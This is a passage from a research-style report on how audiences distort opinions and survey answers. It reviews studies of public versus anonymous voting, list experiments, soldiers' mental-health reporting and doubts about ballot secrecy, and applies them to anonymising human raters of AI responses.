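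Cashman's contract and the Berkeley threshold both need a person or cryptographic system to hold names alongside opinions in the meantime. The laboratory staff could match votes to names, so students in the threshold group whose votes stayed hidden had confidentiality, while the anonymous group was promised that no link would ever exist. Both groups opposed the proposal at about the same rate. A trusted collector seems to have been enough for these students, though the university laboratory had no reason to care how they voted. Raters may be less relaxed when the collector also decides whether to keep employing them.

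### What a listener can recover

If everyone knows public answers are distorted, listeners might correct for it, as experienced employers do with letters of recommendation, where "good" often means "mediocre". If the correction works, conformity does no harm and only makes answers a little more polite.

Braghieri (2024) examined this question in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*. An early version, Braghieri (2021), describes an experiment at another Californian campus, UC Santa Barbara. Students rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed with statements about subjects such as removing Confederate statues, preferred pronouns, cultural appropriation and reparations for slavery. Braghieri assured half of them of anonymity and hinted to the others that fellow participants might see their answers with their names attached. These hints moved the average answer 0.24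 standard deviations towards the end of the scale that students considered more acceptable.

If opinions follow a bell curve and people privately split evenly on a question, a shift of 0.24 standard deviations would change the split to roughly 59 to 41. That is half the size of the Berkeley effect, which seems reasonable because Braghieri averaged over many subjects and only hinted at an audience.

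Students who called themselves moderate or conservative shifted much more than liberals. In private, the gap between the two camps was one and a half times as wide as in public. This is what makes the correction difficult, and Braghieri's theory explains why. In the online appendix to the published article, a person chooses a statement $x$ to maximise

$$\varsigma \, s \, r \, E(\pi \mid x) - c(x, \pi).$$

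Here $\pi$ is the person's private position on a scale where higher positions earn more esteem, and $E(\pi \mid x)$ is the position that listeners infer from the statement $x$. The term $c$ is the discomfort of saying something untrue, which grows as the statement moves away from the private position. The strength of the temptation to do so depends on how much this person cares about their image ($\varsigma$), how sensitive the topic is ($s$), and what fraction of the audience will find out ($r$). When $s \times r$ is small enough, everyone is truthful.

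Suppose everyone cares equally about their image and adds two points to their opinion in public. Someone whose private opinion is 3 says 5, and a listener can recover every opinion exactly by subtracting two. If instead half the people add four points and the other half add nothing, a public 7 could come from someone who believes 7 or from someone who believes 3 and fears disapproval, and the listener can't tell which. Braghieri calls this scrambling. Listeners also lose information when people with different opinions give the same respectable answer, which economists call pooling.

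Pooling is almost built into preference comparisons. On a 0-to-10 scale, raters can all exaggerate a little and still stay in order. A rater comparing two responses can only pick one or the other, so a false pick can't be distinguished from a sincere one.

Braghieri could not observe private opinions directly, so he measured how well the answers predicted things he could observe, including students' characteristics and their choices when money or other real consequences were at stake. He used mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the 2021 version, it was 25% to 50% lower for public answers than for private ones. Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary from Bocconi University, where Braghieri works, gives 30% to 50% for the published study, which added students at UC San Diego. Braghieri's registration of the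 San Diego experiment, *PC 3* (2023), shows that the private group read a promise that even the research team would not match up individual answers.

To correct ratings afterward, a developer would need to know who had changed their answers and by how much, which people are bad at guessing. When Braghieri paid other students to forecast his results, they predicted the average distortion fairly well, but most failed to see that political ideology was the main difference between those who shifted a lot and those who didn't. Many thought that white students and men would shift most, which the data contradicted. As a result, they greatly overestimated how strongly a left-leaning public statement indicated a left-leaning speaker.

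A developer could try to estimate the pattern by collecting some ratings anonymously and some not, but it would usually be simpler to collect them all anonymously.

### Silence that nobody counts

The public list at Berkeley contained 42 votes for the proposal, 24 against and 39 blanks. A student who ignored the blanks would conclude that nearly two-thirds of the campus supported the proposal. That student might then be more reluctant to oppose it, which would make the next list even more lopsided.

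Huang and Ho (2025), in *Breaking the Spiral of Silence*, tested this loop in an experiment in which students discussed controversial political and economic questions. Students whose views others considered inappropriate censored themselves significantly, and the censorship grew over time because their classmates paid little attention to who had stayed silent. When Huang and Ho made silence more noticeable, students' beliefs about their peers became more accurate, and they expressed a wider range of views. According to an earlier abstract by Huang, the participants were Berkeley undergraduates, as in the voting experiment, so the study supports that experiment but doesn't show that the pattern holds elsewhere.

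When someone keeps quiet for fear of disapproval, they leave a misleading record, which someone else then reads as evidence of what sensible people think. The second person is conforming too, but through informational influence, and may be sincere. Introducing anonymity at this point would free the first person to say what they think, but it wouldn't undo the second person's change of mind. Hiding raters' identities therefore works best from the start, before a team has built up a shared and partly false picture of what its members believe.

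Telling people what others really think may not always end conformity, because it can correct a misunderstanding without removing the penalty for dissent. Cashman points out that everybody can know a practice is unpopular while nobody wants to be its first public critic. People may even help enforce a norm they dislike. Cashman cites laboratory work by Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, published in 2009, in which people who had conformed under pressure went on to criticise a lone dissenter in public.

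### Mill's case for being watched

Mill would have objected to this report's assumption so far that the private answer is the correct one and the public answer a distortion of it. He saw voting as a duty to be done in public, because a vote helps decide how other people will live, and someone who has to answer for it can't so easily use it to indulge a prejudice or serve a private interest.

On this view, the public result at Berkeley could be the better one, because anonymity protects thoughtless opinions as well as brave ones. A student voting in secret had no reason to think about transgender classmates, while one whose name would be listed had to imagine explaining the vote to them. Some may have found that they couldn't defend a position they had held casually, and changed it.

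Supporters and critics of public voting both expect public and secret results to differ, so a difference alone doesn't refute Mill's argument that an audience reminds voters of their duty. But if that had happened here, more students should have voted. Instead, 37% of the public group abstained, and the proposal gained few extra votes compared with the number its opponents lost. Some who abstained might say that silence was the considerate option, but that isn't the public duty Mill had in mind.

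The audience also rewarded one answer, since four in five students agreed on which position was more acceptable on campus. The list showed names and votes but no reasons, and this kind of scrutiny pushes people towards whatever view prevails locally. On a campus where opposing the proposal was the respectable position, the same list would presumably have pushed votes the other way, and the two shifts couldn't both have served the common good. Mill wanted the public to criticise votes as well as see them, but a spreadsheet only lets people see them.

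Braghieri's findings count against Mill in another way. If being watched made people consult their real convictions, their public statements should predict their behaviour at least as well as their private ones, but they predicted it worse. A defender of Mill could fairly reply that the behaviour might be selfish too, so the match between private opinions and conduct shows that people are consistent, not that they are right. Mill's argument is strongest where everyone agrees what duty requires and private interest conflicts with it, as when a person must divide money between themselves and strangers. It is weakest where people sincerely disagree about their duty, because an audience can't make them more dutiful without first deciding the question for them. The Berkeley vote was mostly a case of sincere disagreement, since few of the students stood to gain or lose personally.

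Many contentious AI ratings are also of the second sort. A rater choosing between a blunt and a gentle answer about immigration has no money at stake. Careful reading is the exception, because everyone agrees it is part of the job and a rater gains by skipping it. There is therefore a better case for monitoring raters' effort than their opinions.

In the Swiss canton of Glarus, citizens still decide laws at an open-air assembly, voting by raising a card in view of their neighbours. This puts $r$ close to one in Braghieri's formula. But distortion depends on $s \times r$, so open voting might do little harm when the subject is a road or a tax rate and nobody thinks less of a neighbour for opposing it. The Berkeley experiment combined a visible vote with about the most sensitive subject on campus, so its 20 points are a poor guide to how much an audience would distort an ordinary decision.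 Similarly, raters probably feel little pressure over which of two sorting algorithms is clearer, and far more over which of two answers about race is fairer.

### Which vote is the true preference?

By Kuran's definition, the private vote expresses the true preference, but that doesn't settle which vote an institution should use. The anonymous students may still have been influenced, because someone who had absorbed the campus norm would follow it in private too.

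Part of the difficulty is that "which do you prefer?" can mean what a person would like for themselves or what they think should happen to everyone. A student might be happy to compete against anyone and still think the rule is unfair to others, or the reverse. Similarly, a rater might enjoy a sarcastic reply but believe that a system used by millions of people shouldn't give it. Neither answer is false, but a developer who collects a mixture can't tell from the picks which meaning each rater had in mind.

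Mill tied the public-spirited question to a public audience, but a developer can separate them by asking raters to judge what would be best for everyone who might read an answer, while letting them reply in private. That would keep the sense of responsibility Mill valued without asking raters to display it to their colleagues. A developer could test whether this works by varying the wording and the audience separately across four groups of raters. If the public-spirited wording changes private ratings as much as an audience does, the audience was mainly reminding raters of a duty. If the wording has little effect and the audience has a large one, the raters were mainly protecting themselves.

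## Are anonymous survey answers more honest?

In decades of survey research, people have usually admitted more on sensitive questions when they answered anonymously. In one experiment where researchers had independent evidence of the truth, anonymity tripled admissions. On ordinary questions it changes little, and it may make people answer less carefully. Most of this research concerns behaviour, such as cheating or drug use, which researchers can sometimes check against a record. No record shows which chatbot reply a rater privately prefers, so the survey findings are only a rough guide to ratings.

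### Why people misreport

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a sensitive question distorts someone's answer only when four conditions all hold:

1. The person has somebody in mind while answering, such as the interviewer, a spouse in the next room, an employer or the government.
2. The person thinks that this somebody could find out the answer, or guess it.
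3. The person thinks that this somebody prefers a particular answer.
4. The person expects any other answer to have a cost, such as embarrassment, a fine or violence.

Blair and colleagues call the resulting error sensitivity bias. It covers more than social desirability bias, because someone may hide a low opinion of a dictator to stay out of prison rather than to be liked. They write it as $\delta = \pi - \pi^*$, where $\pi^*$ is the share of people for whom something is true and $\pi$ is the share who report it. If 30% of students have cheated and 20% say so, $\delta$ is −10 percentage points.

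In theory, anonymity is enough to remove the bias, since the bias needs all four conditions and anonymity removes one of them. But Blair and colleagues allow that the person respondents have in mind may be themselves, as with an internalised norm, and anonymity can't hide their answers from themselves.

A developer could also try to remove the bias without making raters anonymous, by convincing them that it has no preferred answer. That would be hard for a developer that has given its raters guidelines explaining what it wants.

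### Checking answers against records

The most convincing way to test whether survey answers are honest is to check them against another source. In 1952, 74% of the people in the first American National Election Study reported that they had voted, while official turnout was 63%. The gap may not be entirely due to dishonesty, because some people may have misremembered and voters may have been more willing to take part in the survey.

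Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates under either anonymity or confidentiality, and had outside information about cheating for 79 of them. Of the students who had cheated, 74% admitted it under anonymity and 25% under confidentiality. Describing the behaviour as common or rare made no difference.

The sample was small. If all 79 students had cheated and were split evenly between the groups, the 49-point difference would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way, and a wider one if fewer had cheated. Still, chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. Both groups were protected from outsiders, so the extra admissions probably came from students who didn't want the researchers to identify them. The equivalent for raters is being anonymous to the company that collects the ratings.

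Checking whether anonymous answers are honest is hard because researchers need some way to connect an answer to the truth. They can do this without names if they know that everyone in a group of students has cheated. If they secretly mark the forms instead, the students believe their answers are anonymous when they aren't.

Other checks compare more and less private ways of asking. *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2012) cites a study by Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau that compared people's accounts of their university grades with the university's records. Of those with a poor grade average, 83% denied it to a telephone interviewer, and 62% still denied it online. For a single unsatisfactory grade, the figures were 33% and 20%.

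When researchers have no records to check answers against, they usually assume that more admissions mean more honest answers. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, call this assumption mostly untested, though they find some support for it. In one study they describe, people's reports of risky sex predicted their actual infections better when they answered on a computer than when they answered an interviewer. In another, answers about drug use matched biological tests better when people gave them on a computer than on paper.

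The assumption that more admissions mean more honest answers is weaker for opinions. People gain little by inventing a failed exam, but Blair and colleagues point out that people hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others. If anonymous raters prefer more offensive jokes, some may be revealing their taste while others may be showing off to themselves.

### Soldiers with something to lose

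American soldiers returning from Iraq had to complete a health questionnaire that went on their medical record. Warner and colleagues asked 2,500 members of one brigade to answer the same mental health questions on an anonymous form as well, and 1,712 did so. According to Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*, the answers were strikingly different:

| | Routine form | Anonymous form |
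|---|---|---|
| Met the criteria for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 4.2% | 12.1% |
| Reported suicidal thoughts | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Worried about conflict with a spouse or family | 5.4% | 8.6% |

Suicidal thoughts, probably the most damaging thing on the list to admit, rose nearly fourfold, while family conflict rose by about 60%.

Soldiers chose whether to fill in the anonymous form, so those with problems may have been more likely to take part. Of the 1,712 who did, about 207 (12.1%) had depression or PTSD. But even if none of the 788 who did not take part had either condition, the rate among everyone invited would be 8.3%, about twice the routine rate.

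Besides disapproval, these soldiers feared damage to their careers, and many believed that a bad result would delay their journey home, although a former Army psychiatrist told Psychiatric News that such delays were never official policy. Like Chilean farm workers with landlords, they feared practical consequences that Berkeley students on an emailed list had less reason to fear.

The British study *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (Fear, Seddon and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 611 troops in Iraq in early 2009. Every second questionnaire was anonymous, and the others asked for a name, date of birth, service number and address. The researchers reduced the penalty for reporting symptoms by telling everyone that commanders would not see individual answers and that nobody would be referred for treatment. Anonymous and named answers still differed on some questions.

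Among troops who answered anonymously, 4.8% had probable PTSD, compared with 1.7% of those who gave their names. These percentages represent 15 people and 5 people, so the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 8.6. The anonymous group also had a higher rate of common mental disorder symptoms, 22.9% compared with 18.1%, but that difference could be due to chance. Fear and colleagues suggest that troops may see a trauma disorder as a greater sign of weakness than ordinary distress.

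The questions about stigma fit that explanation. Of those who gave their names, 34.2% agreed that seeking help would make them look weak, compared with 46.6% of the anonymous group. More of the anonymous group also said that seeking help would be too embarrassing, but about 41% of both groups thought it would harm their career. Troops seem to have been less willing to admit shame under their own names than to complain about the system. Fear and colleagues tested many questions without adjusting for the number of tests, so one or two of the differences may be due to chance.

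### How much a promise or a private screen adds

Confidentiality promises have much less effect on average than Ong and Weiss's result might suggest. Singer and colleagues pooled the experiments on this subject in *Confidentiality assurances and response* and found that stronger promises did not improve survey response in general, and improved it only slightly when the questions were sensitive. This fits Blair and colleagues' conditions, because a promise of secrecy can't help someone who has nothing to hide. Respondents may also distrust the promise, since the collector can still identify them.

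A promise of anonymity can draw attention to a danger that people had not considered. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on social desirability bias, that common remedies sometimes fail because they confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. For example, a company that asks raters to compare two recipes might do better to leave out privacy guarantees than to make them read two pages of them first.

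Gnambs and Kaspar studied privacy beyond anonymity by combining 460 comparisons between paper and computer questionnaires, covering 125,672 people. People filled in all the questionnaires themselves, anonymously, so the only planned difference was the screen. They admitted to sensitive behaviour about 1.19 times as often on a computer (95% confidence interval about 1.11 to 1.28). If 10% admitted something on paper, about 12% would admit it on a computer. Gnambs and Kaspar call the measure an odds ratio, but their formula divides one percentage by the other. At a rate of 10%, the two give almost the same answer.

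The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for drugs, alcohol and tobacco. For delinquency and for having been a victim of abuse, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Whether people were alone mattered more. In the American samples, the predicted ratio was 1.61 when people answered alone and 1.18 when others were taking the survey nearby. A classmate can see a screen at least as easily as a sheet of paper.

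Gnambs and Kaspar cite a study in which people thought computer and paper surveys equally anonymous, contrary to the common claim that computers feel more anonymous. They did think the computer more private, and they worried less that someone nearby would see their answers. An anonymous rater in an open-plan office could also worry about being seen, even if the company can't trace the rating.

The benefit of using a computer also changed over time. In Gnambs and Kaspar's model, the ratio was 1.25 in 1995, 1.08 in 2000 and 1.19 in 2005, perhaps because the novelty wore off before web surveys became common. Their newest data are from 2010, and people who have since heard about data breaches and targeted advertising may find a computer less reassuring.

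The percentages in these studies are hard to compare because some describe everyone and others describe only people with something to hide. If a fifth of the students at a college had cheated, a 49-point rise in the share of cheaters who admit it would raise the college-wide rate by only about 10 points. In ratings, the people with something to hide may be a majority. If 60% of raters privately preferred the less respectable response, the same rise among them would move the total by 29 points. Few raters would feel as threatened over a chatbot's reply as a student does over cheating, so the real shift in ratings is probably much smaller.

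### The list experiment

Researchers can also hide each person's answer by asking only for a count. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its employees have lied on an expenses claim. It gives 500 of them, chosen at random, four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and asks how many are true without asking which. Another 500 get the same four statements plus "I have lied on an expenses claim". The groups should match on the harmless statements, so any difference between their averages comes from the extra statement. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of employees have lied. If only 20% admit it when asked directly, the direct question underestimates the share by about 10 percentage points.

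An employee who says that three of the five statements are true doesn't reveal whether the one about expenses is among them. Answering "five" does reveal it, so researchers choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

Blair and colleagues illustrate the list method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the country's 2007 election. The harmless items included seeing campaign posters and meeting a politician. For some people the researchers added receiving money from a party or politician, and for others they added voting for a party or politician because of the money. The list and the direct question gave similar estimates of how many people had received money, but the list gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had let it decide their vote. People were apparently willing to admit receiving money but less willing to admit that it had decided their vote.

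List experiments give noisier estimates than direct questions. In Blair and colleagues' example, 2,000 people answer a question where the true figure is 50% and direct answers overstate it by 10 points. The standard error is 1.1 points for the direct question and 4.1 for the list experiment, so the list's variance is about 14 times as large. A list experiment would need 28,000 people to match the precision of 2,000 direct answers. With 1,000 people, it gives a better estimate only if the direct question is wrong by more than about 5.5 points.

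That rules it out for collecting AI ratings routinely, because most pairs of responses get only a few raters. A developer could still use it for an audit by choosing a handful of contentious comparisons and paying for thousands of answers to each.

### Subjects on which people hide the truth

Blair and colleagues tried to collect every list experiment conducted through 2017. They found 264, from 92 papers, in which researchers had expected a bias and had also asked the question directly. The average bias was usually below 10 percentage points, but it varied a lot by subject.

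| Subject | What researchers expected | Average bias in direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for an authoritarian regime | Too many claims | +14 points |
| Opposition to an authoritarian regime | Too few admissions | −8 |
| Selling votes | Too few admissions | −8 |
| Voting in an election | Too many claims | +7, but possibly zero |
| Racial prejudice | Too few admissions | +4, but possibly zero |
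| Religious prejudice | Too few admissions | −1, but possibly zero |

Bias is largest when people who might learn a respondent's answers could imprison the respondent. Even then, the studies differed widely, and Blair and colleagues expect half of all such questions to have a bias between 4 and 24 percentage points.

Researchers had expected people to conceal racist views, but direct questions drew slightly more racist answers than list experiments did. Answers about gay people showed no clear bias either. People who held these views may not have minded saying so, at least on the narrow questions they were asked, or the lists may not have made them feel safe.

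The lists may also have been too noisy to detect a bias. Blair and colleagues calculate that 98 of the 264 studies were so small that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth. They claim only to rule out average biases as large as 10 or 15 points in most subjects, and a 10-point bias is enough to turn a 60–40 majority into a tie. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson found substantial under-reporting of anti-gay sentiment and of gay identity and behaviour, even when people answered anonymously and in great privacy. An average near zero can therefore include questions on which many people hid their views.

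The list also can't remove a bias that comes from how people see themselves, because it hides an answer from interviewers and bystanders but not from the person giving it. The difference between list and direct answers therefore roughly measures how much of the distortion depends on an audience, which is the part anonymity could remove.

That part looks smaller in these surveys than in the Berkeley vote, where publishing names cut opposition by 20 points. Survey respondents usually answer to a stranger they will never meet again, while the Berkeley students' names went to people on their own campus. A rater who works for months under the same supervisor is probably more exposed than the respondents and less exposed than the students. Making ratings anonymous should therefore help an in-house team more than a crowd of one-time online workers.

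### Students who use AI

Researchers can also ask people about their peers, on the theory that it is easier to be honest about someone else. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) tried this with 338 university students to find out why self-reported surveys of AI use disagree by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. Students' reports of their own use and their peers' use differed by about 30 points.

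Kale told The Hechinger Report that students don't want their peers to think they are dishonest or can't do the work. Some may also fear their teachers. According to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?*, some teachers allow AI with citations and others ban it.

As KQED points out, the students may have overestimated their peers' AI use instead of, or as well as, underreporting their own. If 60% of students said that they used AI and guessed that 90% of their peers did, the true figure could be anywhere between the two, or even outside them. Overestimation is plausible because Braghieri's students in California were poor judges of how their peers' opinions would change in public. Without usage logs or a comparison between named and anonymous answers, we can't tell from the 30-point gap how much AI use students hid because they had an audience.

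### Does anonymity make people careless?

Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues argued in 2012 that researchers had overlooked a drawback of complete anonymity, which is that people who can't be held to their answers may put less effort into them. Jarrett (2012) describes their test of this idea in *Anonymity may spoil the accuracy of data collected through questionnaires*.

In the first experiment, students spent 45 minutes researching the mountain pygmy-possum online. A researcher then made a show of deleting their search history, but hidden software had recorded every site they visited. Half of the students wrote their names and other details on a questionnaire about their internet use, and half left that section blank. The anonymous students admitted to more embarrassing habits, such as looking at pornography, but gave less accurate accounts of the sites they had just visited. Many of them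 also gave repetitive answers later in the questionnaire, which suggests they had stopped thinking about the questions.

In two follow-up experiments, students could eat M&Ms and jelly beans while filling in questionnaires, and then reported how many they had eaten. The anonymous students were again less accurate, whether the researchers promised anonymity before or after the students had a chance to eat, so the promise must have affected the reporting and not just the eating.

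Careless answers can look like honest admissions, which weakens some of the evidence above. When few people have anything to admit, a random tick is much more likely to add a false admission than to remove a true one. Suppose 1.2% of soldiers really had suicidal thoughts, as the routine form indicated, and 7% of those who took the anonymous form ticked yes or no at random. About half of that 7% would tick yes, and the form would show 4.6%. Warner and colleagues recorded 4.7%, so a small careless minority could in principle have produced the whole increase.

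Carelessness can't explain Ong and Weiss's result, though. If every anonymous student had answered a yes-or-no question at random, about half of those who had cheated would have admitted it, but 74% did. Carelessness also can't explain why so many more anonymous British troops said that seeking help would make them look weak. More than three-quarters of the anonymous group would have had to answer at random to raise the share from 34.2% to 46.6%. These two results are therefore better evidence that anonymity makes people more honest than the larger ratios for rare problems are.

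Lelkes and colleagues were cautious about how widely their findings applied. College students often fill in questionnaires to meet a course requirement, and a promise of anonymity may have led them to think nobody cared how well they did it. The accuracy tests also asked about websites and sweets, where a correct answer depends more on memory than on willingness to admit something. Both sides could be right, since anonymity may make people more honest on questions they are afraid to answer but less careful on questions they find tedious.

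Fear and carelessness both affect ratings, but random clicks do less damage than fear because they make a result less precise without reversing it. If a fifth of raters clicked at random, a developer could make up for the lost precision by collecting about 56% more ratings. But if careless raters favor one kind of response, such as the longer one, they shift the result just as conformity does.

Anonymity also makes careless raters harder to notice. Fear and colleagues point out that named questionnaires let researchers follow the same people over time, and Ghafouri and colleagues could find raters who contradicted themselves only because the data linked each rater's scores. In the British survey, 16 of the anonymous troops did not give their sex, while everyone who gave a name also gave their sex. The 16 may have been careless, or worried that the answer would help identify them.

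Accountability can improve honesty as well as effort. Hanmer, Banks and White warned some Americans that their answers about voting would be checked against public records. The warning reduced false claims of having voted and made the answers more accurate. It works only when a record exists and the researchers know whose record to look up. A developer collecting anonymous ratings could instead mix in comparisons where one response is plainly wrong and discard any session where the rater chooses the wrong one.

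## What if people doubt that they are anonymous?

Anonymity reduces conformity only among people who believe they are anonymous. More than a century after American states adopted the Australian ballot, many Americans still suspect that someone could find out how they voted. In one experiment, an official letter about the safeguards for ballot secrecy led some people to vote for the first time, though similar letters from a private group had much less effect. Some suspicions are well founded, because details other than a name can identify a person.

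Even modest doubt can change a close result. In the example of 1,000 raters, 120 switched away from response B because they had an audience. With anonymity, all 120 returned and B won with 52%, but only because they all believed the guarantee. If a quarter of them still think someone can trace their answers, only 90 return and B loses with 49%. B wins only if fewer than one in six of the 120 doubt the guarantee.

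### Americans who doubt the secret ballot

For *Is There a Secret Ballot?*, Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2012) added questions about secrecy to a nationally representative American survey. A quarter of respondents did not believe that their ballot choices were kept secret. More than 70% said they told other people how they voted, so many voters choose to give up their secrecy, although their listeners cannot verify what they say.

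The share of people who doubt their anonymity depends on how the question is asked. *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy* (Dowling, Doherty and colleagues, 2019) reports a December 2010 survey in which only about 12% said their choices were not kept secret. But when respondents were reminded that the law requires secrecy and asked how hard it would be for politicians, union officials or their employer to find out their choices anyway, 36% said it would be not too difficult or not difficult at all. Many people apparently accept that the rules promise secrecy but think a determined person could get around them. A company that asks its raters only whether the ratings are anonymous could easily miss this kind of doubt.

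In the 2012 study, doubters also seemed to vote more in line with the groups around them. The pattern was clearest in union households, where social pressure would normally favour the Democrat. Among party supporters, the effect of doubting formal secrecy was not statistically significant.

This is what one would expect if doubters were voting to please people who might find out. But Gerber and colleagues only observed who had doubts and how they voted, and the two could be linked in other ways. Someone whose friends all belong to the same union may hear more rumours about votes being checked and also sincerely agree with the union. Or the vote could cause the doubt, if people who have given in to pressure later tell themselves that the union would have found out anyway. The researchers held party, union membership and political ideology constant, which makes the simplest alternatives less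 likely but doesn't rule out these two. To show that doubt changes behaviour, researchers would have to change what people believe about secrecy and then see what they do.

### Letters about secrecy

Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2011), in *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?*, came close to doing this in Connecticut before the 2010 midterm election. They worked with the Secretary of State, who oversees the state's elections, to send letters timed to arrive in the last four days before the vote. They were most interested in people who had registered since the 2004 election but had no record of voting.

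One letter explained that poll workers list who voted but not how, that nobody can match a ballot to a name, and that voters fill in their ballots in a private booth. Another explained that poll workers may not ask people how they voted and that campaigners must stay away from the polling place. Some people received a letter with both explanations. To check that any effect came from the information about secrecy, the researchers sent other people official letters that only mentioned the election or described the office's work.

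Among the recent registrants, 17.0% of those who got no letter voted, compared with 20.4% of those who got a letter about secrecy. The official letters that left secrecy out had no detectable effect. Compared with those, the secrecy letters raised turnout by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 6.5). Letters about anonymity and letters about intimidation worked about equally well, and combining the two messages added little. Letters that appealed to civic duty raised turnout by about one percentage point, which could have been chance.

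The secrecy letters had no more effect than the other letters on people who had voted before, who had probably seen for themselves how a polling place works. In the 2010 survey, 20% of people who had never voted expected their ballot to carry something that could identify it as theirs, and another 37% didn't know. The secrecy letters brought some non-voters to the polls, which suggests that such doubts were not just an excuse for staying at home.

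Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2014), in *Ballot Secrecy Concerns and Voter Mobilization*, followed the Connecticut registrants for two more years. In the November 2012 general election, turnout was still about 1.5 points higher among those who had received a secrecy letter in 2010, although a gap of that size could be due to chance. In a small primary that August, baseline turnout was only 1.3%, and the gap of 1.1 points was unlikely to be due to chance.

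The same study tested a letter that a private group, the Voter Participation Center, sent before the 2012 vote on whether to remove Wisconsin's governor. It went to unmarried women and members of minorities who had no record of voting. Turnout was 14.0% among those who received the letter and 12.9% among those who didn't, a borderline statistically significant difference. The group sent no comparison letter, so a simple reminder might have raised turnout as much.

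*Nongovernmental Campaign Communication Providing Ballot Secrecy Assurances Increases Turnout* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2017) describes a much larger test that the group ran in six states during the 2014 midterms. The letter about secrecy again raised turnout by one point, and the sample of 281,929 people made this estimate precise. But a letter that mainly told people where to find voting information, with one clause about secrecy, raised turnout by 0.8 points.

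| Who received the secrecy letter | Turnout without a letter | Change compared with no letter | Change compared with a letter that said little or nothing about secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut 2010, recent registrants who had never voted | 17.0% | +3.4 points | +3.9 |
| Connecticut 2010, past voters | 62.6% | +0.1 to +1.2, but possibly zero | −1.6, but possibly zero |
| Wisconsin 2012, registrants who had never voted | 12.9% | +1.1 | Not tested |
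| Six states 2014, recent non-voters under 55 | 12.9% | +1.0 | +0.2, but possibly zero |
| Six states 2014, recent non-voters over 55 | 25.8% | −0.3, but possibly zero | Not tested |

The Connecticut result is therefore the only good evidence that the information about secrecy mattered in itself. The letter may have worked better there because it came on official letterhead. Gerber and colleagues cite a test by Malhotra and colleagues in which an email from a county registrar raised turnout modestly, while identical emails from a fictitious voter group had no effect. But nobody has sent the same secrecy letter from a government office and a private group in the same election. The private letters also differed in other ways. In 2014 they warned people that someone might phone them after the election to discuss their experience at the polls, which could have made the letters less reassuring.

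These experiments measured only turnout. They did not measure whether the letters changed anyone's beliefs, and they could not show whether people voted differently. A voter who fears exposure can stay at home, but a rater who needs the money can't turn down the work and may choose the safe answer instead. The turnout results are a better guide to raters who are free to skip comparisons.

### What voters saw at the polling station

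Some doubts about the secrecy of the ballot reflected what people had experienced when they voted. Of the in-person voters that Dowling and colleagues surveyed, 22% said there was no curtain or screen around the place where they voted, and over 20% said someone walking by could have seen their choices. Only 3% said a poll worker had looked at their ballot and seen whom they were voting for.

Other beliefs were almost certainly mistaken. About 6% said they had written their name on the ballot, and 36% of those asked thought elected officials could use voting records to find out how they had voted. Another 11% said their ballot had something on it that could identify it as theirs, and half of these mentioned a code, such as a voter identification number. Some may have remembered a number from another form. People who voted by machine or voted early were more likely to report such a code than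 people who used paper on election day. A rating page that displays a long session number could cause the same worry, even if the number means nothing.

Voting at home did not remove the doubts. About 42% of people who voted by post believed officials could find out their choices, and 23% said at least one other person was in the room as they filled in the ballot. More than 6% showed someone the completed ballot. The 23% figure doesn't support Dowling and colleagues' claim that most postal voters don't vote in private. Raters who work at home have the same problem.

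Dowling and colleagues conclude that most doubts come from misunderstanding, not from badly run polling stations, and that the remedy is better information. That seems right for voters who believe that officials can look up their vote, but information doesn't help the fifth who had no screen. They also describe a field experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues in which more private polling arrangements made voters, mainly those in the local political minority, more confident that their votes were secret. If doubt is also concentrated among raters with unpopular opinions, the unpopular answer will lose more votes than we would expect from the overall share of doubters.

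### When doubt is justified

In Argentina, parties have bought votes even though the ballot is secret. Surveys from 2002 suggest this works on poorer voters when a party can watch what they do, guess fairly accurately how they voted, and credibly threaten to punish them. Information that looks harmless can expose a rater in the same way.

Individual votes are easiest to work out in the smallest groups. If all twelve members of a team mark response A, the total reveals everyone's choice. A running total can also reveal individual votes. If a dashboard shows seven votes for A among twelve raters, then eight among thirteen after one more person votes, anyone who knows who was working then can tell that this person chose A.

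Demographic questions divide a large group into many small ones. Suppose a company asks 200 raters for their age in six bands, gender with two options, education at four levels, and which of five regions they live in. That makes 240 possible combinations. If every combination were equally likely, about 87 raters would have one that nobody else shared. If the company asked only about age and gender, there would be 12 combinations, and almost certainly every rater would share theirs with someone else. Real groups are uneven, though, so even two questions can identify someone, such as the only woman over 60.

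Someone whose details are unique in the data can be identified only by people who know those details. An outsider would need another source that lists names with ages and regions, but an employer already has one.

A rater's answers can identify them without any personal questions, if the company stores each person's answers together under a number. Suppose all 200 raters judge the same ten pairs of responses, and a colleague learns over lunch how one of them answered. If raters chose at random, there would be 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and the chance that nobody else had the same one would be about 82%. Real raters agree with one another more often than that, so the colleague would need to know more answers to be as sure. Once the colleague found the match, they could see all of the rater's other answers.

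Written comments are riskier, because people mention their jobs, their children or the country they grew up in, and have their own habits of spelling and phrasing. A supervisor who reads someone's emails every day might recognise the writer of an unsigned comment. Comparing one comment with the writing of hundreds of employees used to be slow, but a language model could do it quickly, so a company can no longer assume that nobody would try.

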